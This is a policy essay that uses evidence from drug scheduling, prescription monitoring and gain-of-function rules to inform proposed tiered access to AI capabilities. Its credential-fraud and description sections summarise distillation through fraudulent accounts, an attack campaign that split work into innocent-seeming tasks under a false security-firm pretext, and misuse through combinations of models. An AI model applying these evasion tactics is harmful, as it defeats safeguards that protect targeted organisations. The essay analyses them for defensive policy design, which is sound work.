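People who can't qualify for a tier honestly will look for ways around it, even if reviews and expiry dates keep it up to date. Some make a variant that isn't on the list, some get the credential by fraud or use somebody else's, and others describe their work so that it falls into a lower tier. Drug regulators have dealt with unlisted variants and misused credentials for decades, while the fiercest arguments over how work is described have been about virus research.

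### Variants that the list doesn't name

A chemist who slightly alters a controlled drug may produce an analogue, a drug that works in much the same way but is on no schedule. New analogues keep appearing. The European Union's drugs agency recorded 50 new psychoactive substances in Europe in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). Worldwide, 755 such substances were on the market in 2024, 118 of them new, according to the *World Drug Report 2026* from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

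Governments struggle to list new drug analogues one at a time. Officials told GAO that the DEA typically took over a year to control a new fentanyl analogue by emergency order, despite the short notice period. By then more analogues had appeared, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021).

Congress had tried to solve this in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which covers drugs that nobody has invented yet. It treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a drug in Schedule I or II. The Congressional Research Service says that similarity in either chemical structure or effect on the nervous system is enough, while GAO says the Act requires both, which is how most courts have read it.

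There is no agreed test for substantial similarity. In 1992 federal judge Babcock threw out charges over the drug AET, which prosecutors said resembled two listed hallucinogens. He held that the definition, as applied to AET, gave no fair warning and did not guard against arbitrary enforcement. The DEA listed AET by name the next year. Three decades later, people convicted of selling a synthetic cannabinoid asked the Supreme Court to review the same definition. According to the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024), experts on both sides of their trial had agreed that there was no objective scientific standard. That is the defendants' account, but federal officials told GAO something similar, describing trials as a "battle of the experts" and citing one substance that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third.

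A verdict in one case doesn't settle the next, so prosecutors must prove similarity every time. They must also prove that the product was meant for human consumption, though it is often labelled otherwise, as Roll Call's *Law Enforcement Struggles to Prosecute on Synthetics* (2013) reported from a Senate hearing. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *McFadden v. United States*, they have had to show that the defendant knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains.

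Prosecutors charged about 62 people under the Act in its first 25 years, and 280 in roughly the next two. Some still avoid it when they can. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 federal cases involving a fentanyl analogue also involved a Schedule I drug, which gave prosecutors an easier charge.

### Controlling a whole family

The DEA's emergency order of February 2018 instead put in Schedule I every unlisted compound that differs from fentanyl by one or more specified changes to its structure. A short definition of this kind can cover many compounds. For example, one that allows six versions of each of five parts of a molecule covers 6⁵ = 7,776 compounds. The actual class contains thousands, and the effects of many are unknown, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Congress extended the order several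 times before making the class permanent in July 2025.

Police laboratories' reports of unlisted fentanyl analogues fell by 89% after the order, but the fall is only about 17% if the 11 analogues that the DEA had listed by name shortly before it are included. The laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with unlisted analogues in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019. The 11 listed analogues account for another 5,065 reports in the later period, bringing its total to 5,852. The comparison is rough, and GAO didn't try to establish what caused the fall.

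The number of new analogues is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The new ones were also much rarer on the street. Prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the class provision by December 2020, so if the order caused the decline, it did so mostly by removing the incentive to invent new analogues.

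Chemists can also switch to a different family of drugs. China controlled fentanyls as a class in May 2019, and a different group of opioids, the nitazenes, then began appearing worldwide. China controlled the nitazenes by their core structure in July 2025, and a third group, the orphines, followed, according to CADCA (2026), an American network of anti-drug coalitions. CFSRE's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), from a US forensic research centre, reports that nitazenes declined in late 2025 as orphines replaced them.

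China's controls probably sped up this succession, but they can't explain all of it. The first potent orphine had reached Europe by about 2019, and UNODC (2026) dates the rise of the most commonly reported one to 2024, before the nitazene controls. The newer families also haven't displaced fentanyl in the United States. DEA (2025) reports that its laboratories had analysed 1,048 nitazene exhibits since January 2020, compared with about 60,000 of fentanyl powder and tablets.

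Defining drugs by structure also catches harmless compounds, because a small chemical change can transform what a drug does. Carfentanil differs from fentanyl by a few atoms and is 100 times as potent. Naloxone is structurally similar to heroin but reverses heroin overdoses. The DEA removed benzylfentanyl from control in 1986 after finding no evidence of abuse potential, yet campaigners told GAO that at least three people were prosecuted for it as a Schedule I drug after 2018. The 2025 Act made research on Schedule I drugs easier but included no fast way to remove a compound from control if it turns out to be harmless.

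### Britain's ban by effect

Britain went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply, for human consumption, of any substance capable of a psychoactive effect, including new molecules as soon as they are invented. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and drugs that other laws already control.

The open trade in new psychoactive substances collapsed. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling them, and most British websites dropped them or closed before the ban began, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). Use fell, especially among people aged 16 to 24. However, street dealers became the main source, and new substances were still found, though in few samples. The Home Office suggested that people still had a reason to invent them because penalties were lighter under the new Act than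 under the Misuse of Drugs Act, and that many inventors were trying to get round other countries' laws anyway. It couldn't prove how much of the change the Act caused, because the ban covered the whole country and left no area for comparison.

When a law bans substances by their effect, defendants can argue that theirs is exempt. In 2017 two Crown Court trials ended in acquittals because judges decided that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was a medicinal product and therefore exempt, as Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reported. The Court of Appeal later ruled the other way. Even with the broadest definition in place, the government still listed the gas by name as a Class C drug in 2023.

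| Definition | Example | What gets round it | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | Most entries in the US schedules | Any new variant | Very little |
| By similarity | Federal Analogue Act | Cases where experts disagree | Drugs whose sellers had no fair warning |
| By structure | Fentanyl-related substances | A different chemical family | Inactive or useful relatives |
| By effect | Psychoactive Substances Act | Arguments over exemptions | Anything ordinary that nobody thought to exempt |

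Britain's drug advisers want a generic definition for the orphine family and separate entries for its known members. An AI schedule could do the same. Naming individual tasks would give users certainty, and a broader class defined by effect, such as "code that breaks into a system without its owner's permission", would cover tasks that nobody had thought of. The class would need a test for what belongs in it, and it would sometimes be too broad, as Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 was.

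Vague definitions do less damage in an access rule than in a criminal law. Judge Babcock objected to sending people to prison under words they couldn't interpret in advance. A user whose request is refused under a vague access rule can appeal, and the provider can reword the rule the same week. If lying to get access became a crime, that offence would need a much more precise definition than the tier.

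### Genuine credentials, dishonest holders

Drug law relies on doctors, so a corrupt doctor can get around it while holding a valid licence. Pill mills are clinics that hand out opioids for cash after little or no examination. By 2010, according to the CDC, Florida had 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices. The state made pain clinics register, police raided them, and a 2011 law stopped most doctors from dispensing these drugs. Florida's death rate from oxycodone overdoses halved between 2010 and 2012. The DEA had registered these doctors, and their purchases were on record well before anyone acted on the information.

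Patients can deceive honest doctors by visiting several and telling none of them about the others. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers" in the United States*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) classed 0.7% of opioid buyers in 2008 pharmacy records as probable doctor shoppers. These people averaged 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers and bought about 4% of the opioids by weight.

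States responded with databases of each patient's controlled prescriptions. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) found that signs of misuse became significantly less common where the law required doctors to check the databases. Databases with much the same records had no effect on those signs where checking was optional.

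Telehealth made larger pill mills possible. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, an online company that treated attention deficit disorder, of conspiring to distribute Adderall and other stimulants illegally. According to the Justice Department, the company arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million. Prosecutors said it kept first appointments under 30 minutes, limited what its prescribers could learn about patients and pressed them to prescribe to people who didn't qualify. The prescribers had real licences, so checking them would not have revealed that the company had weakened the judgement a licence is supposed to guarantee.

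An AI schedule that let universities or security firms approve their own staff could have the same problem. A firm that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve too many, so whoever delegates the decision also needs to monitor each firm's approvals.

### Fraudulent accounts

The best-documented credential fraud in AI so far has been commercial. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but they can also use it to copy a rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

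Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't stand out for a busy programmer.

Patterns across accounts revealed the campaigns. Many accounts sent near-identical requests aimed at the same few abilities, and some shared payment methods or timing. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

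Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. Designers of a schedule would want to give these same groups easier access, but fraud by a few makes entry harder for legitimate applicants.

The tighter checks don't seem to have ended the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories were sending their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presenting the answers as their own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation that month, and Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).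 The growing number doesn't show that fraud is increasing, because Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns.

These campaigns targeted general skills such as coding, so they are weak evidence of how often people cheat their way into a restricted cyber tier. They still matter to a schedule because Anthropic expects copied models to lack the original's safeguards, which means one successful fraud could make a capability available outside every tier.

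### The same work under a milder description

Biologists have argued for more than a decade about which experiments count as gain-of-function research. Broadly, the term covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including much routine genetics. Regulators want a much narrower category. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review for work on enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

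The most bitter dispute concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit whose NIH grant paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to build hybrid bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH asked whether the pause applied to this work. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, partly because nobody had shown that the bat viruses made people ill. The NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

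In 2021 the NIH said that mice given one hybrid had become sicker than mice given the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH still held that the work fell outside the 2017 definition. Its principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress in 2024 that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term, but not in the regulated one. (The NIH says the hybrids were genetically too distant from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source.)

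Applicants can influence how an experiment is classified without lying, since they know the most about it and have the most to gain from a narrow reading. Even the choice of comparison can decide the category. In 2022, scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. The hybrid therefore looked more dangerous than Omicron but weaker than the original virus, and the university described it as a weakened version of the original.

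President Trump's executive order of May 2025 tried to leave less room for this. It defines "dangerous" gain-of-function research by a list of outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and covers work that either seeks or achieves one of them. A laboratory therefore can't avoid the rule by stating a modest aim if its work unexpectedly produces a listed outcome. But the order also requires that the research could have "significant societal consequences", which somebody still has to judge. The disputed wording of the July 2026 policy leaves similar room for argument.

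Users can make a harmful project look milder by splitting it into small tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers gave Claude small technical tasks that looked innocent out of context, and claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. The safeguards judged each request by its description, so the attack became clear only when the operation was viewed as a whole. The attackers got into a few of the targets. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days tracing it, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

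Attackers can also split a task across models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that they can give the difficult but harmless parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one with few safeguards. Neither model has to do anything that its own tests would flag.

### What a provider can see that a pharmacist can't

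A pharmacist sees a prescription, the person collecting it and, usually, a record of that patient's other controlled drugs. The company hosting an AI model sees the full text of every request, on all its accounts, as it arrives. It can therefore detect large-scale fraud much more easily, such as thousands of accounts making nearly identical requests. No pharmacist could have noticed that pattern among strangers in different towns. The company can also more easily catch a user who splits a project into separate requests on one account, provided it keeps the records and reviews them together. And it sees unlisted variants directly, since a user who wants a new kind of help has to ask for it.

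Even a company that sees everything will get many false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier invented example, and a monitoring system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. Among a million users, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. The company can't close accounts based on these flags alone. It needs human reviewers or further evidence, such as links between accounts, and attackers can keep working in the meantime.

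Monitoring helps least when an approved user is dishonest. A penetration tester who secretly works for criminals sends the same requests as an honest colleague, and the text doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the test. Monitoring is also little help when an employee lends out a login and keeps the volume normal. A pharmacist is better off because a doubtful prescription carries the name of a doctor who has supposedly examined the patient, and the pharmacist can call the doctor to check. An AI company could do something similar by requiring a named contact at the target organisation and checking a sample of jobs.

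The company also cannot see what happens on someone else's system. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers, but the industry has no equivalent of the prescription database, where a pharmacist can look up what a customer obtained elsewhere. If a person splits a project between two companies, each has only a partial record, which may look innocent. A shared database of users' requests might catch some of these people, but it would also store the private questions of a very large number of honest users.

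## Has drug scheduling reduced harm?

Fraud and evasion weaken drug controls, but weakened controls may still do more good than harm. This is hard to measure because drug deaths rise and fall for many reasons. American opioid deaths dropped by nearly half between June 2023 and October 2025, while fentanyl was becoming scarcer and weaker, according to States Newsroom's *Drop in opioid overdose deaths nears 50% since 2023* (2026). Someone who simply compared deaths before and after a prescribing rule that began in those years could have credited the rule with the whole drop.

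Researchers look for natural experiments, in which a rule changes in some places and not in others. Suppose overdose deaths rise by 10% in states with a new rule and by 30% elsewhere, and deaths in the two groups had followed similar trends until then. The rule may well explain the difference. Most of the best studies of American drug controls use this method, which economists call difference-in-differences.

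The studies cover three separate questions: whether the targeted supply fell, whether misuse fell, and whether total harm fell, counting deaths, untreated pain and the effects of enforcement. Supply fell in all four American cases below, but overdose deaths clearly fell in only one.

| Change in the rules | Supply | Misuse | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocodone moves from Schedule III to II, 2014 | 22% fewer prescriptions in the first year | Not measured | Effect on deaths unknown |
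| Doctors must check a patient's prescription record, ten states by 2013 | 2.4% fall in the share of Medicare patients taking opioids | 8% fall in the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers | No significant change in poisonings |
| Identity checks and purchase limits for cold medicines, 2004–2006 | 36% fewer methamphetamine laboratories | No detectable change in use | Fewer toxic laboratories |
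| Three-copy forms for Schedule II drugs, five states in 1996 | Less than half as much OxyContin | Less misuse of OxyContin | An estimated 34% fewer overdose deaths |
| Britain moves cannabis down a class in 2004 and back up in 2009 | No legal supply to measure | Reported use fell after the first move | More people caught for possession |

### Fewer prescriptions, but larger ones

Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that Americans usually take in combination tablets such as Vicodin. The tablets moved from Schedule III to Schedule II on 6 October 2014, which ended refills and routine prescriptions by phone.

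Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) used national pharmacy data to measure the effect of stricter rules on hydrocodone combination drugs. U.S. Pharmacist's *Stricter Vicodin Regulations Significantly Reduce Use* (2016) reports 26.3 million fewer prescriptions in the first year, a drop of 22%. *Prescriptions for Hydrocodone-Containing Combination Drugs Drop* reports that the number of pills fell by 16% and that lost refills accounted for 74% of the drop in prescriptions. That is about 19 million refills. Most of the effect came from making patients and doctors take an extra step, which didn't require doctors to change their minds about hydrocodone.

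The number of pills fell by less than the number of prescriptions, so the average prescription grew by about 8%. Doctors who can't offer refills have a reason to write larger first prescriptions, and some surgeons seem to have done so. *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* (Habbouche, Lee and Steiger, 2018) found that general surgery patients received more opioid after the change, an increase equivalent to 28 mg of morphine, or between five and six standard 5 mg hydrocodone tablets. The increase after heart surgery was 123 mg. Even patients who had not been taking opioids before surgery received more, and leftover tablets are a common source of diversion.

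Some patients switched to other drugs. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by 4.9% in the first year. Walley (2016), in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, noted that this did not fully offset the fall in hydrocodone prescriptions, and that the figures covered only 12 months and did not show any effect on pain treatment, addiction or overdoses.

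After hydrocodone was rescheduled, the share of older women with early breast cancer using it fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%, according to *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*. Their doctors turned mostly to tramadol, codeine and oxycodone. A review, *Opioid deprescribing*, also finds a shift towards codeine and, to a lesser extent, tramadol. Whether switching reduced harm depends on the replacement, since codeine is weaker than hydrocodone and oxycodone is stronger.

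The stricter schedule also gets credit for some changes that would have happened anyway. *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products* reports that hydrocodone prescribing to 9.2 million privately insured patients fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015, but that period began 16 months before hydrocodone was rescheduled in October 2014. Among lung cancer patients near the end of life, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no sudden change that month, only a steady decline in all opioids over several years.

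All these studies measure prescriptions or doses, not deaths. An effect on deaths would be hard to isolate because the rule changed nationwide on the same day, leaving no states for comparison, and fentanyl was spreading through the illegal supply at the time.

### Checks that doctors have to make

States introduced prescription databases at different times and with different rules, which allows a better test. Buchmueller and Carey found that the databases reduced signs of misuse only where doctors had to check them. They studied a random 5% sample of people in the drug plan of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, from 2007 to 2013. In that period, 17 states set up a database without compulsory checks, and ten required doctors to look up the patient in at least some circumstances.

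Where checks became compulsory, the share of opioid users who got prescriptions from five or more doctors within six months fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. The share who collected a new supply well before the last one should have run out fell by 6%. Some people may have gone to other states instead, since patients began getting more of their opioids from doctors there, although the increase was only marginally significant.

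Optional checking of prescription databases failed mainly because few doctors did it. In the first year of Florida's database, fewer than one doctor in ten created a login. Rhode Island officials estimated that doctors consulted the state's database for only 10% of prescriptions. When New York made checking compulsory in 2013, registered users increased fourteenfold and daily searches rose from under 400 to over 40,000.

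Buchmueller and Carey found no significant fall in opioid poisonings, even though people who visited many doctors were much more likely to suffer one. Patients who lost a prescription may have found opioids in other ways. The study could also easily have missed a modest fall, because only about 0.2% of opioid users in the sample, roughly 530 people across all the states, had a poisoning in any six months. Research on prescription monitoring databases and fatal overdoses has had mixed results, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*.

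The Australian state of Victoria made checks compulsory in 2020, when Australia also tightened the rules for subsidised opioids. *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* reports that, among people with opioid prescriptions, opioid-related emergency visits fell, visits related to other substances rose briefly, and hospital admissions did not change. Because the two rules began together, their effects can't be separated using these figures.

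### Information or inconvenience?

States set up the databases to inform doctors, but compulsory checks also take time, and that inconvenience alone might deter doctors from prescribing. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, separated the two effects using insurance records of emergency department visits. They compared Kentucky, which made checks compulsory in 2012, with states that had not. Emergency patients generally can't choose their doctor, so patients seeking out lenient doctors didn't distort the results.

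The method depends on patients who had not filled an opioid prescription in the past six months. Their database records contain nothing to alarm a doctor, so any fall in their prescriptions must come from the effort of logging in or the feeling of being watched. Prescriptions to these patients fell, but they fell further for patients with an opioid history and furthest for those with signs of misuse. The extra decline is the effect of the information in the records. By this calculation, inconvenience accounts for 69% of the decline and information for 31%. The split assumes that inconvenience affects patients with and without an opioid history equally when they have the same diagnosis.

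The inconvenience also improved prescribing. For patients with no recent opioid use, prescriptions fell sharply for conditions such as low back pain, where opioids usually aren't appropriate, but did not change for conditions such as fractures, where they clearly are. Doctors were willing to log in when they thought the patient needed the drug. Patients with no recent opioid use were also slightly less likely to return to an emergency department in the following year. The insurance records contain no measure of pain, so it's unclear whether some patients suffered more.

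Some checks are too convenient or too narrow to have this effect. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the most comprehensive mandates reduced opioid prescribing after emergency visits. Buchmueller and Carey likewise found that the quantity of opioids fell most where doctors had to check every patient rather than only those they suspected, though narrower laws still reduced visits to multiple doctors.

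### Fewer laboratories, but as much methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold medicines, can be used to make methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted its sale in shops. Customers typically could buy no more than 3.6 grams a day or 9 grams in 30 days. Most of these states also required customers to show identification, and many shops had to record their names in a logbook and keep the medicine behind the counter. Federal law then extended similar rules to the whole country. These rules, like some other controls outside the five schedules, resemble the AI proposal's Identified tier.

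Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, used the rules' different starting dates to estimate their effects month by month. The rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. A 2013 draft of the study broke this down by size. The number of laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated fall for the largest laboratories, 22%, was not statistically significant. Police can count only the laboratories they discover, and the logbooks may have helped them discover more, so the true fall may have been somewhat larger.

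As far as the researchers could tell, people did not use less methamphetamine. The share of workers who failed a drug test for amphetamines stayed the same, and the estimate ruled out a change of more than about a tenth. Positive tests among hospital patients and drug arrests did not change significantly either. The price stayed around $49 a gram, and the drug may have become slightly purer.

The likely explanation is that other suppliers filled the gap. Small laboratories made only a minority of the methamphetamine that Americans used, and seizures at the Mexican border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006. Laboratory incidents also began to rise again after their steep decline, partly because groups of people pooled pseudoephedrine that each had bought within the legal limit (Pharmaceutical Commerce, *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*,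 2013).

The rules still did some good, because home laboratories produce toxic waste and can catch fire. D'Este (2015) also estimated, in the preliminary paper *Drugs and Crime in the US*, that the rules cut property and violent crime by 8% to 16%. It isn't obvious why crime would fall if drug use did not, unless making the drug locally itself causes crime. That result needs confirmation.

### Three-copy forms and OxyContin

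The strongest evidence that a drug control saved lives comes from the triplicate programmes that some states added to Schedule II. These programmes required doctors to write Schedule II prescriptions on three-copy state forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the pharmacy sent the third to a state agency that looked for suspicious patterns. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had such programmes when Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in January 1996.

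*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared those five states with the rest. It drew on internal Purdue documents obtained from settled court cases, including research with focus groups of doctors before the launch. Doctors in triplicate states disliked the extra work and feared that the government would question their decisions. Researchers hired by Purdue concluded that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

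By 2000, states without triplicate prescription rules were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Supplies of hydrocodone, which was then in Schedule III and needed no special form, were almost identical in the two groups. This suggests that the triplicate states weren't simply more cautious about opioids in general. Surveys from 2004 to 2013 also found a large gap in OxyContin misuse but no meaningful gap in misuse of other painkillers.

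Before 1996, the triplicate states had more overdose deaths than the others, though the trends were similar. Within a few years they had fewer, and the gap kept growing. The table gives the additional deaths in states without the forms, compared with what those states would have had with them. It draws on the 2021 version of the study by Alpert and colleagues.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people | Increase |
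|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Over the whole period, states without the forms averaged about 12.3 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people. With the forms, they would have had about 4.2 fewer, a reduction of 34%. Opioid overdose deaths alone would have been 45% lower. From 2011 the extra deaths increasingly involved heroin and fentanyl, as people who had misused OxyContin moved to illegal opioids after Purdue made the tablets harder to abuse.

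Five states are a small group, so the researchers checked whether the states' low overdose growth might be a coincidence. No combination of five other states had growth as low in all three periods. The result also held when they compared only the largest states, only urban counties, or only states with other kinds of monitoring. They lacked figures for Purdue's early marketing in each state, so that part of the explanation relies on the company's plans and later data.

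The forms themselves didn't give lasting protection. Indiana and Michigan dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as fast as in states that had never had one. The five triplicate states abandoned their forms by 2004 but kept their advantage. The best explanation is that Purdue concentrated its sales visits on doctors who already prescribed the most, so states with few early prescribers continued to get less marketing. Between 2013 and 2016, drug company payments to doctors to promote OxyContin were still 44% to 71% higher per person in the other states.

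OxyContin was in Schedule II, the strictest schedule available for a medicine, in every state, so the study is not evidence that scheduling worked. Schedule II did not prevent the harm in most of the country. The difference came from a small additional burden that some states already had in place when the product arrived, which discouraged the company from selling it there.

### Britain's change of penalty

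Britain's reclassification of cannabis tested the effect of changing penalties, not access. The move from Class B to Class C in January 2004 lowered the maximum sentence for possession, and the move back in January 2009 raised it again. Cannabis stayed in Schedule 1 throughout, so the rules on who could lawfully handle it didn't change.

The first move relaxed the law less than it appeared to. Ministers had expected it to end the power of arrest for possession, but the government kept that power after objections from police officers, politicians and parts of the press, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Policing cannabis as a Class C drug*. Chief police officers advised their forces to give street warnings for most offences rather than make arrests.

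Shiner (2015), in *Drug policy reform and the reclassification of cannabis in England and Wales*, found that police stepped up their efforts against minor possession after the reclassification, and recorded offences kept rising even as fewer people reported using the drug. Shiner wants possession removed from the indicators that measure police performance, because officers who need results have a reason to pursue easy cases. A lighter penalty that is quicker to apply can therefore affect more people than a severe one.

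The government's concerns about cannabis included its effect on mental health. The University of York reported a statistical association between Class B status and higher hospital admissions for cannabis psychosis, the opposite of what would be expected if the stricter class protected people. Ian Hamilton, one of the researchers, thought changes in cannabis use were an unlikely explanation and suggested changes in policing or in mental health services. The study covers only one country and two dates, so it can't show that the class affected admissions, but it weakens the claim that moving cannabis to a higher class would reduce them.

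### What the controls cost

The natural experiments measure the benefits of control better than its drawbacks. Alpert, Evans and their colleagues did not try to estimate how much pain OxyContin relieved, and Dobkin and colleagues left it to later work to study the burden on people who just had a cold.

Tighter scheduling may leave some pain untreated. *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling* (2026) found that after hydrocodone moved to Schedule II, older Americans with metastatic lung cancer had more emergency visits and hospital stays that doctors coded specifically as cancer pain. The increases were modest, didn't appear in the study's main, broader measures of pain, and may have had other causes. The database checks look less harmful in this respect. Buchmueller and Carey found that they did not reduce the share of cancer patients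 receiving large quantities of opioids, and that poisonings among these patients fell.

Triplicate forms probably restricted legitimate treatment more. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors requested them, so more than two in five could not prescribe a Schedule II opioid to anybody, including patients in severe pain. This low uptake is part of the reason the forms kept OxyContin out, which benefited some patients and harmed others.

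A production quota set too low leaves patients without medicine. When American pharmacies ran short of the stimulant Adderall from late 2022, many people blamed the DEA's limits. The DEA and the FDA replied in 2023 that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of the amount their quotas allowed. That weakens the case against the quotas, but they may still have contributed, because a company that has used up its own share can't simply use a rival's.

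Schedule I also slows research, as Mikos argued in the case of marijuana. This loss is hard to quantify because it consists of trials that never took place.

People convicted of possession may lose their jobs or their freedom, and any count of total harm should include these losses. Britain's experience after 2004 shows that the number of people punished depends on police incentives as well as on the law.

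### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that a small extra step before access can greatly change behaviour. Ending refills removed about 19 million hydrocodone prescriptions in a year, and requiring doctors to log in to a database reduced prescribing even for patients with clean records. An AI provider could similarly require users to sign in again, describe their project or wait a day before using a sensitive capability. People with a real need would probably accept this, as Kentucky's doctors did for patients with fractures, while idle or careless use would fall.

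The comparison with Kentucky is imperfect because the doctors who had to log in gained nothing from a patient's misuse, whereas an attacker would gain from passing an AI provider's check and would put up with the inconvenience. The pseudoephedrine rules are a better guide to how attackers would behave. They sharply reduced the number of small laboratories, but determined buyers pooled their purchases and larger producers elsewhere kept the market supplied. Making access take more effort should deter casual misuse, but capabilities that could cause severe harm also need vetting.

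Drug controls can also succeed by reducing harm on average, but that isn't enough for some AI capabilities. An 8% fall in the share of people visiting many doctors is worthwhile because each of them does limited damage. If a single user could cause a disaster with a biological weapon, turning away 8% or even 36% of malicious users would leave most of the risk in place.

Whoever grants access should have to check the applicant's record first. If a university approves its own staff for a restricted capability, a log of each person's past violations will do little unless the approver has to open it before approving them. Most doctors ignored an optional database, and busy administrators have no obvious reason to behave differently.

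Triplicate forms worked because they were in force when OxyContin was launched. Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped them two years earlier, fared no better than other states without the forms. Similarly, an access tier that is in place when an AI capability is released can shape which customers a developer pursues, before habits form and sales staff come to depend on those customers, while a tier introduced later has to take access away from existing users.

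Developers can make their own rules easier to evaluate than the rescheduling of hydrocodone, which took effect everywhere at once. A company could introduce a new check for a randomly chosen half of eligible accounts, then compare confirmed violations and abandoned legitimate projects in the two groups after three months. This would be reasonable for an identity check on moderately risky work. For the most dangerous capabilities, leaving half the accounts unchecked would be too risky, so the company would have to rely on weaker evidence.

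## Have biosafety levels and pathogen rules reduced accidents or misuse?

The effects of biosafety rules are harder to study than those of drug controls. Economists could compare American states that adopted drug controls at different times, using pharmacy records and death certificates to measure the results. Biosafety researchers have no complete register of infections caught in laboratories, and nobody knows how much work laboratories do at each level. They also have no comparison group, because no laboratory would grow a lethal virus without precautions.

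### Counting infections without a register

Most knowledge of laboratory accidents comes from voluntary reports. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* reports that in many countries laboratories must record accidents in their own ledgers, but the information never reaches the national level. The catalogue *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no earlier list is complete.

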